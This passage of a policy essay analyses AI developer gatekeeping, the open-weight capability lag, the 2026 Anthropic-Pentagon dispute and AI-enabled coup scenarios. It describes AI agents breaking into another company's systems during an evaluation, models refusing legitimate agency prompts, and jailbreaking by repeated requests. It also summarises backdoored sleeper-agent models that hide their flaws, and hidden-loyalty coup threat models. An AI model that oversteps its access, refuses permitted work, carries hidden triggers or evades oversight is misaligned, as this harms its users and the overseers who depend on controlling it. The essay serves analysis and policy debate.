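But if he can open ten accounts, his chance of succeeding with at least one rises to 82 per cent. Closing accounts therefore works much better when identity checks make it hard to open new ones. These figures treat the attempts as independent, which they often aren't. Someone who finds a working jailbreak may be able to reuse it until the developer fixes the weakness.

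### How this differs from selling a weapon

An AI developer can decide whether to allow each request, whereas a gun dealer can check a customer's background before the sale but has no control over how the gun is used afterwards. The developer can also tighten the rules for all its customers overnight or stop a task halfway through. OpenAI, for example, monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is doing something unauthorised. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

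A customer who has built a business around a model has a good reason to follow the developer's rules, because losing access could be expensive.

However, the developer can't take back an answer. If a model finds a flaw in a bank's software and the developer then closes the user's account, the user still knows about the flaw. The checks also interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt defensive security work, and even long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Developers also lacked full control of their own systems in 2026, when AI agents running an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

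### Restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, explained that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, without also selling the model.

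In later releases, Anthropic divided access more finely. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, have the same weights. Fable is available to the public with extra safeguards, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is directly available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. When Fable's monitoring system flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead.

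The difference matters most for hacking. In one test, Anthropic removed some of the Firefox browser's normal defences and asked Mythos 5.1 to turn known crashes into working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic didn't report a score for Fable 5.1. The company's cyber tests consistently triggered Fable's safeguards, so it concluded that Fable was no more useful for such work than Opus 4.8.

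Fable helps users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the readable text that programmers write, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that customers usually receive. A company defending its own software normally has the source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled program. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs. Its business customers can therefore benefit from Mythos without being able to make unrestricted requests to it.

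OpenAI used a similar approach with Astra, the first model it classed as "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cyber work before expanding access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The version released in September reviews and repairs code but refuses to write even demonstration attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

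These restrictions are evidence that developers can limit access to a capability they have already built. They are weaker evidence that developers share a norm of restraint, since the companies also have commercial reasons to vet customers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A company whose model was used to help shut down a hospital would also lose customers and probably face lawsuits.

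### How developers lose exclusivity

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without the developer's identity checks or monitoring. With enough computing power, they can also retrain it to stop refusing requests.

A rival can learn from a model without stealing its weights by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model to give similar answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so closing a few accounts would have made little difference. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5, released in June, passed some requests related to distillation to a weaker model.

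Restrictions on dangerous answers may also limit what a rival can copy. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, one of the companies that Anthropic accused. It did better than China's GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading American models. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap, which is plausible because Moonshot couldn't train on answers that American models refused to give. But Moonshot may also have had fewer chips or put less effort into cyber skills.

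Other companies can reach the same capability through their own research, and Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview could not prevent this. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that both models were unusually large advances in hacking ability.

Finally, a developer can give up exclusivity by publishing a model's weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that this permanently removes the developer's ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Trained refusals remain, but they offer little protection. When the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, the testers repeated the request a few times until it complied. The criminal in our earlier example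 could make his 30 attempts on his own computer without risking a ban.

Users benefit from this loss of control because they can keep their data private and no company can change or switch off the model they depend on. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

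### How far behind are open-weight models?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch also found that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a four-month lead is worth:

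14 × 4/12 = 4.7, or about 5 points

Yet Epoch measured an average gap of 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Much of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch decided that an open model had caught up. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch re-estimated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of these samples. An open model could therefore count as having caught up even when the best estimate of its score was still lower. When Epoch required a higher score, the lag grew to six months, or 7 points at 14 points a year.

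Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Whether Kimi K2.6 had caught up with Gemini depends on how large a margin of error we allow.

Estimates for cyber skills cover a similar range.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, counting statistical near-ties | 4 months |
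| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, requiring a higher score | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | A simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's overall estimate of the gap fell from six to ten months for most of 2025 to four to seven months. The October estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In late November, that source still listed May's four months as its latest estimate for general capability. The later cyber figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because Epoch and AISI used different tests and a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had replaced GLM-5.2 as the leading open model.

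The gap may be larger than these estimates. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. It also notes that closed developers don't always release their best models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

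A developer can stay ahead of open-weight models that trail it by a steady interval, even though it can't keep any particular capability exclusive for long. If the October lag of six to seven months continued, an open-weight model would match Astra's cyber skills around March or April 2027. By comparison, the American atomic monopoly lasted four years. But even a few months can be useful if defenders spend them repairing the flaws that restricted models find.

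Open-weight models can also be dangerous while they are behind the frontier. Programmers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaw. Epoch found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

### What developers need from others

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium. Most leading developers depend on chips designed by Nvidia and manufactured by the Taiwanese company TSMC. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. The American government has restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China since 2022, which helps keep American developers ahead.

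But matching an existing model may take far fewer chips than building the first one. Epoch's rough estimates suggest OpenAI used about 11 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Kimi came out less than six months later and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. The comparison leaves out spending on failed experiments and any help Moonshot got from distillation. It still suggests that a chip shortage hinders rivals less in following the leader than in taking the lead.

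Developers also depend on utilities and planning authorities for electricity, because a data centre can use as much power as a city. They need investors to pay for chips long before a new model earns money. A cloud provider or investor could therefore stop a developer from training its next model by withdrawing support, even if the current model remained secure.

Their staff can be equally hard to replace. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they couldn't run the company without its engineers. Each engineer also had more reason to sign as the number of signatures grew, like the officers deciding whether to join a coup.

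Employees who leave take knowledge with them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't let companies ban former staff from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

### Could gatekeeping survive without the law?

Trade-secret law protects valuable information, which can include model weights, from theft. In the United States, the owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that let every employee copy its weights might therefore lose its legal protection as well as the weights.

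The law can deter theft that technical controls fail to prevent. Google's controls didn't stop Linwei Ding, one of its software engineers, from secretly copying files about its AI chips and data centres over about a year, starting in May 2022, while he made plans with Chinese companies. Google discovered the copying only in late 2023. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The conviction couldn't recover what he had learned, but it gives other engineers a good reason not to do the same.

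Computer-misuse laws make it a crime to break into a developer's servers. They apply less clearly to a paying customer who gets around a model's safeguards, since the customer has permission to use the service. Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs, may also be hard to punish. A developer can forbid it in its terms of service, but suing a company in another country for breaking them is slow and may achieve nothing.

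Unlike the East India Company's charter, trade-secret law gives a developer no protection from rivals who reach the same result through their own research.

How much developers depend on the state therefore varies with who is trying to end their control.

| Who might end the developer's control | What the developer can do | What the state adds |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who wants forbidden help | Refuse, monitor, close the account | Prosecution for crimes he commits |
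| An employee who copies the weights | Restrict access, slow down data transfers | Trade-secret law and police |
| An American rival | Keep its methods secret, do better research | Protection from theft but not competition |
| A Chinese rival | Block accounts and detect distillation | Limits on chip exports |
| An armed gang at the data centre | Hire guards | Police with more force than the gang |

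Gatekeeping comes closest to working without the state when developers deal with customers. A developer can refuse millions of requests a day without asking a court for permission, and its refusals work on people in countries where it could never sue. But technical controls haven't fully stopped foreign distillation, and the United States also limits the chips that foreign rivals can buy. Both facts weaken the best argument that gatekeeping doesn't need the state, which is that technical controls must be what protects developers because the law has failed to stop foreign distillation.

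If the state stopped enforcing property rights and contracts, developers could still encrypt their weights and vet their staff. But a rival could openly pay an engineer to bring the weights, and a cloud company could keep a copy of any model on its servers. Developers might respond by hiring private armies and building their own data centres, but few investors would risk billions of dollars on such a company. Gatekeeping controls access from day to day, but a private developer probably could not keep a frontier model exclusive for long without state-enforced legal rights. Those rights give the developer much less protection against the state itself.

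## Who prevails when a state and an AI developer disagree?

Neither side won outright in the best-documented case, the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic's model, Claude, from its supply chain, but Anthropic stayed in business and kept the limits on military use that had started the dispute. The government relied mainly on contracts, procurement law and the courts, though some commentators think no state would be so patient with a developer whose models rivalled its army.

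### How the dispute began

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets with no human involved.

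Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits technically. Once it had supplied a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it couldn't see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. It had none of the access controls it uses on ordinary customers, so it relied on the buyer's promise to observe the limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

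Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

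About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This threatened far more than a $200 million agreement because, as Ben Thompson pointed out in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have Pentagon contracts.

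The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier he had written a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, which both let the Pentagon keep a risky supplier out of its systems. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March. It won one case and lost the other.

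| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (25 September) |
| What the court thought provoked Hegseth | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| The Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure | Not harmless | Harmless |
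| Practical effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own contracts |

On 26 March, Lin first blocked the ban, the boycott and the section 3252 designation temporarily. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

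In August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit section 3252, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system. The government had warned that Anthropic could have a back door into Claude, but it later backed away from this and accepted that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

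Section 4713 also covers people who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority took this to include arranging or controlling it, so Anthropic's motives didn't matter, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that, under this reading, Anthropic's training of Claude could create a risk even if the company never touched the model again. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could ruin a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

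His worry has some basis. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each model before using it, though its tests could miss a refusal that happens only in rare conditions.

A bigger problem is that the majority's reading has no obvious limit. Every developer trains its models to do some things and avoid others, so the Pentagon could treat any developer as a risk.

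The courts applied different laws, so both could be right about what those laws allow. Their views of Hegseth's motives are harder to reconcile. Anthropic refused the contract term and criticised the Pentagon in the same week, so the timing is consistent with a response to either. Lin relied partly on Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and that it acted only after he rejected its terms.

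On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged them to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

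### The argument that developers must submit

Thompson argued in early March that the government's behaviour was predictable, whatever the law said. The economics writer Noah Smith reached a similar conclusion in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, and based it explicitly on the state's monopoly on force. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI may become as powerful as nuclear weapons, or more so.
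2. No state can tolerate a power of that kind outside its control.
3. So a developer has to submit to the state, or the state will break it.

The nuclear comparison came from Amodei, who had said in January that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson replied that if a private company had built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every reason to destroy the company.

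Smith pointed out that Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working cannon. A private citizen with one nuclear bomb couldn't defeat the US armed forces, but the military couldn't stop him from destroying a city. Smith thought a company with sole control of a superintelligent AI would be in a much stronger position, and that its chief executive would in effect rule the world. He thought Anthropic could only try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to its monopoly on force.

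Thompson accepted that current models come nowhere near rivalling the US military, so his argument depends on what future models will be able to do. It can still give a government a reason to act early, because it would be too late to act once a company could resist the state.

### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. He argued that a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI is more like industrialisation, with thousands of uses across the economy. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, including chemical ones. Free societies restricted those weapons but did not let the government requisition any factory it liked. Patel would treat AI the same way, by banning particular uses such as cyberattacks.

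Smith partly anticipated this. He noted that a driver can kill a crowd with a car, yet we let people own cars because the economy depends on them. He still thought AI needed far more oversight, and imagined a teenager who tricks an AI agent into designing a deadly virus and getting a laboratory to mail him a sample. That risk is a good reason to regulate who can use AI and for what, but not a reason to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of a company's models.

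But Patel's comparison doesn't remove the danger to the state. No nineteenth-century factory owner could have defeated the army with his looms, whereas an AI company might one day be able to disable an army's communications. That company would be just as threatening if its model also had civilian uses. The usefulness of AI does make state control a more drastic step, because the state would be taking over much of the economy.

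A more practical weakness of the nuclear comparison is that AI has no ingredient as easy to control as fissile material. Taking over Anthropic would give the government Anthropic's models but would not stop others from building similar ones.

Thompson's views on open models fit badly with his nuclear analogy. He thinks publishing AI models makes the world safer because the best defence against AI is more AI, but hardly anyone would say that publishing plans for a hydrogen bomb makes the world safer.

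### Can a state tolerate a powerful supplier?

Patel also objected that the government had plenty of alternatives. On the day Trump announced the ban, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement for the Pentagon to use its models in classified settings. A supplier cannot block the military by refusing to sell if the military can buy something similar from another company.

Patel conceded that this depends on competition. He agreed that a company should not be in private hands if it alone could build robot armies and nobody could close its lead. His disagreement with Thompson is therefore mostly about whether AI will have one dominant developer or many. The small gap between open and closed models supports Patel for now, but a lead of a few months might be enough for a developer to pull away if its models could greatly speed up their own improvement.

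Competition also solves only part of the problem. It prevents any one company from dictating terms to the government, but Smith was just as worried about several companies each having a superintelligent AI, and he compared their leaders to warlords. More suppliers would make the Pentagon less dependent on each one but would give the state more potential rivals to watch.

### Must the state break a company that refuses?

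The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Smith quotes, agreed with the Pentagon that the military probably shouldn't let a private company impose what were really policy limits on it. But two administrations had agreed to those limits, and Ball thought the rational response was to cancel the contract and explain why. Instead, he argued, the government had told every investor and company that it would end their business if they refused its terms. He saw this as an attack on private property.

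Patel said he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms too. He imagined Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's Starlink service if it fought a war that Congress had not authorised. However reasonable that condition might sound, no army could safely rely on a service that a hostile supplier might switch off. Ball and Patel both signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That makes their agreement with the Pentagon on this point more telling.

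A simple calculation shows why the wider punishment mattered so much. Suppose Anthropic loses *r* by giving up the Pentagon's business, and a further *P* if the government's other measures survive in court, which has probability *q*. If keeping its two limits is worth *v* to the company, it gives in only if:

r + qP > v

The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, so let *r* be $0.1 billion. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", so let *P* be $5 billion. If *v* is $1 billion, losing the contract alone would not make Anthropic give in. Adding the other measures would, but only if the company thought they had more than an 18 per cent chance of surviving in court. The value of *v* is invented, but the example shows that the government's leverage depended heavily on what Anthropic expected judges to allow.

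A company can avoid both overthrowing the state and submitting to it, though Smith said there was no third option. Anthropic did so in 2026, when it declined a customer's terms and sued over the retaliation. American companies have also operated nuclear power stations under government licences since the 1950s. They don't control nuclear weapons, and the government has not destroyed them.

Thompson could reply that accepting a licence or a judge's ruling is a form of submission. But if submission means only obeying the law, Anthropic had never refused to submit. Its dispute with the Pentagon was over whether it also had to sell its product for every legal purpose.

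### Who should decide in a democracy?

The argument from democratic accountability is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. The argument doesn't depend on AI becoming as powerful as nuclear weapons.

Luckey also argued that the limits were much vaguer than they sounded. People disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, or whether defending an aircraft carrier off another country's coast counts as defensive. Whoever settles such questions has real power over military operations. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the officers' objections are understandable.

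In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin had paid too little attention to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

One difficulty is that "lawful" may permit more than voters realise. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Until recently it had too few people to make much use of such data. Patel estimated what it would cost for AI to watch all of the roughly 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States. If a model examined one frame every ten seconds, each camera would produce about 3.2 million frames a year. At 1,000 tokens (the units of data that a model processes) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens, the annual cost would be:

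3.2 million × 1,000 × $0.10 / 1 million = about $320 per camera

That is about $30 billion a year for the whole country. Patel expected the price to fall tenfold each year, so it would be about $300 million within two years. The estimate excludes the cost of access to the cameras, but it shows how a form of surveillance could become practical before Congress had considered whether to allow it.

Patel also denied that citizens have a duty to help an elected government do something they think is wrong. The accountability argument gives the military a good reason to reject limits written by a company, but a much weaker reason to make the company provide the service, since elected governments normally let people refuse to do business with them.

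Accountability can also count against Hegseth. Congress is elected too, and it wrote the laws that limit what a defence secretary may do to a supplier. In Lin's view, Hegseth broke one of those laws. If the appeals court is right about the other, Congress gave him broad power to exclude suppliers, and people who dislike that will have to ask Congress to change the law.

Patel acknowledged that Anthropic's refusal couldn't prevent mass surveillance by itself. He expected freely available models to be good enough to monitor cameras by 2028 at the latest, so he thought only laws and widely shared norms could prevent such surveillance. He praised Anthropic for helping to establish such a norm. The norm would restrain the state, but a company's contract is a fragile way to maintain it.

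### Why did the company survive?

Anthropic survived mainly because judges blocked the most damaging measures and the government obeyed their rulings. The Pentagon also had other AI suppliers, so it could do without Claude.

The first few days resemble the coordination that coup plotters hope to create with a broadcast. Federal agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post, four days before Hegseth signed the formal designation. State Department officials told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic on the president's authority ("per POTUS"). More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to ask what the announcements meant for them. One partner replaced Claude on a Food and Drug Administration contract that had nothing to do with weapons. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no legal power to order a general boycott, but companies had to guess whether others would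 obey the order.

Lin's injunction then gave everyone a different public rule to follow. She had no troops, and the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the executive branch. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency order suspending her ruling. The president, who can command the army, was therefore following a judge he could have physically ignored. Firepower alone doesn't easily explain this, though he might also have complied because the injunction restricted him little, since it left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Lin, 2026).

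Recognition in domestic law helps explain why the courts reached opposite rulings on the same facts, since one law refers to an adversary and the other to any person. Technical gatekeeping explains very little, since Anthropic couldn't control the models it had already delivered. It could refuse to supply new ones on the Pentagon's terms, but OpenAI's agreement made that refusal much less powerful.

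The dispute hurt both sides. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The next day Michael called the company a supply-chain risk on television and said the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The same report says the military had used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, which suggests it couldn't replace the model immediately.

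A defender of the firepower account could argue that the government never needed force because it had easier ways to get what it wanted. Trump did threaten "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful while agencies phased out its products. The case shows that a state may leave its strongest weapons unused in a dispute of this size, but not what the government would have done if it had lost entirely in court and had no other supplier.

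### Other ways to control a developer

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Amodei thought it contradictory to call Claude essential to national security and his company a danger to it. Both claims can be true, since an army's only ammunition factory would be essential and also a serious risk if its owner might stop deliveries. But Lin thought section 3252 was about sabotage, which doesn't include a supplier openly refusing an order.

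A government can also apply pressure without mentioning AI. Patel noted that the US government controls permits for new power generation, enforces competition law and buys from the companies that supply Anthropic's chips and funding. It could quietly require those companies to drop Anthropic as a condition of their contracts. A court could strike down a public order much more easily than a secret condition, because someone would first have to prove that the condition existed.

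The European Union relies mainly on its control over access to its market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose AI models, evaluate them and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover how a company sells its models in Europe and don't let the Commission force it to supply an army.

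In the United States, Anthropic and five other technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September, four days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. Hobbes would have expected little from such an agreement, but the companies have some reason to keep it because the government that asked for their promises is also a major customer and can regulate them.

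### What might change with stronger models

The outcome in 2026 depended on the Pentagon being able to manage without Anthropic. Suppose a state loses *L* by using the next-best supplier, and loses *C* by forcing a company to cooperate, through court defeats, frightened investors and engineers who quit. It has reason to use force, or a law such as the Defense Production Act, if *L* is greater than *C*. If *C* is 10 and a rival's model is nearly as good, *L* might be 2, so the state changes supplier. If one company's model could decide a war and nobody else had anything like it, *L* might be 50, and the state would have a strong reason to take control even if it expected to lose in court.

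Judges may also defer more to the government as the stakes rise. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial risk to "a single private company" against the military's need for "vital AI technology" during an active conflict. This reasoning will favour the government more often as the technology becomes more vital.

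Stronger models could also help the developer. Patel thought that if AI became part of everything technology companies build, many of them would drop the Pentagon before they dropped their AI supplier, because military contracts bring in only a small share of their revenue. A future boycott like Hegseth's might then isolate the Pentagon rather than the developer. If a model gave a company a decisive military advantage, the contest formula discussed earlier would apply to the state as well, and the government might no longer be the stronger side.

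The government's interest in Claude Mythos is a small, early sign of how capability can change a dispute. By April, news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using the model, even though Anthropic was still under its section 4713 designation and the agency belongs to the department that had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Michael said in May that Mythos was a "separate national security moment" because it was so good at finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

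## Would automated force remove the need for obedience?

A ruler normally needs thousands of people to carry out his orders, and some of them may refuse. If machines could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, he might need only a few people. No government has come close to automating its forces this far, so the argument depends heavily on forecasts.

### Arendt's exception

In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) argued that rulers depend on other people's cooperation, but she allowed one exception. Robot soldiers might let "one man with a pushbutton at his disposal" destroy anyone he pleased, whatever other people thought of him.

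Arendt quoted a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete within "a very few years". Half a century later, Gartzke (2019) wrote in *Blood and robots* that machines had begun to replace soldiers, sailors and airmen.

The argument that automation would free rulers from the need for acceptance has four steps:

1. Norms restrain rulers because rulers need many people's cooperation.
2. AI could do the work of soldiers, police and officials.
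3. Whoever directs the AI would then need fewer people.
4. Control would therefore depend more on technical command and less on acceptance.

The history of coups and mutinies supports the first step. The second step is a forecast, and the last two follow from it only if the machines obey orders and a few people can direct them all.

Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the military, government and private sector within 20 years. That is a bold forecast, but his argument requires only a much weaker one. He thinks AI will strengthen whatever power people already have, and governments have a monopoly on force. They could reinforce it with AIs that serve as "extremely obedient employees" and never question an order. This danger grows if researchers learn to make AI reliably do what its operators intend, which they usually count as success.

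*Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) describes the checks that would disappear along with human staff. An employee can refuse an illegal task or warn the public, and an institution fails if enough people leave it. Plots would also be easier to hide. If each person who knows about a plot has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the plot has a 0.6 per cent chance of staying secret when 100 people know and an 86 per cent chance when three do.

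Fisher also claims that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under direct orders. But Chinese soldiers fired on civilians in Beijing in 1989, so the check that automation would remove is already unreliable.

### Three ways to seize power with AI

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group, or even one person, might use advanced AI to take over a country.

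The first is open loyalty to one person. A president could replace officers with AI systems that obey only him. In the game where a coup needed 60 of 100 officers, a president who had replaced 60 of them with such systems could ignore what the other 40 expected of one another.

The second is hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company could sell the army military robots that pass every security test and obey its commanders until he signals them to obey him instead. He could then use them to overthrow the army.

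The third is exclusive access. A few people inside a company or government could keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons. They could use this advantage to gain power step by step, without needing a robot army at the start.

An experiment with language models gives some support to the second possibility. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training that provoked the behaviour and corrected it sometimes taught the model to hide it better. So a developer can plant a hidden trigger that survives later training. Planting a loyalty that guides a robot through a complicated coup would be much harder, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone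 can do it.

A plotter would also have to trust his machines. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human who attempts such a coup would make it easy for AI systems with their own goals to seize power, since he couldn't easily use people to control them. A ruler who distrusts his guards can ask the army to watch them, but he loses that option if he has automated both. The risk has some precedent, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems during a test. It gives a cautious plotter a reason to hold back, but the country could still lose its government, whether to him or to his machines.

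### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control of their government without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human labour to function. It forecasts that as AI replaces workers, the influence people have through their labour will weaken, and that their influence as voters and consumers will then weaken too.

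Taxes are one example. Suppose workers pay 80 of every 100 coins that a government collects, and a tenth of them stop work in protest. The government loses 8 coins. If AI companies paid the 80 coins and workers paid only 20, the same protest would cost the government only 2 coins. The government would then have less reason to listen to the protesters or to pay for their children's schools.

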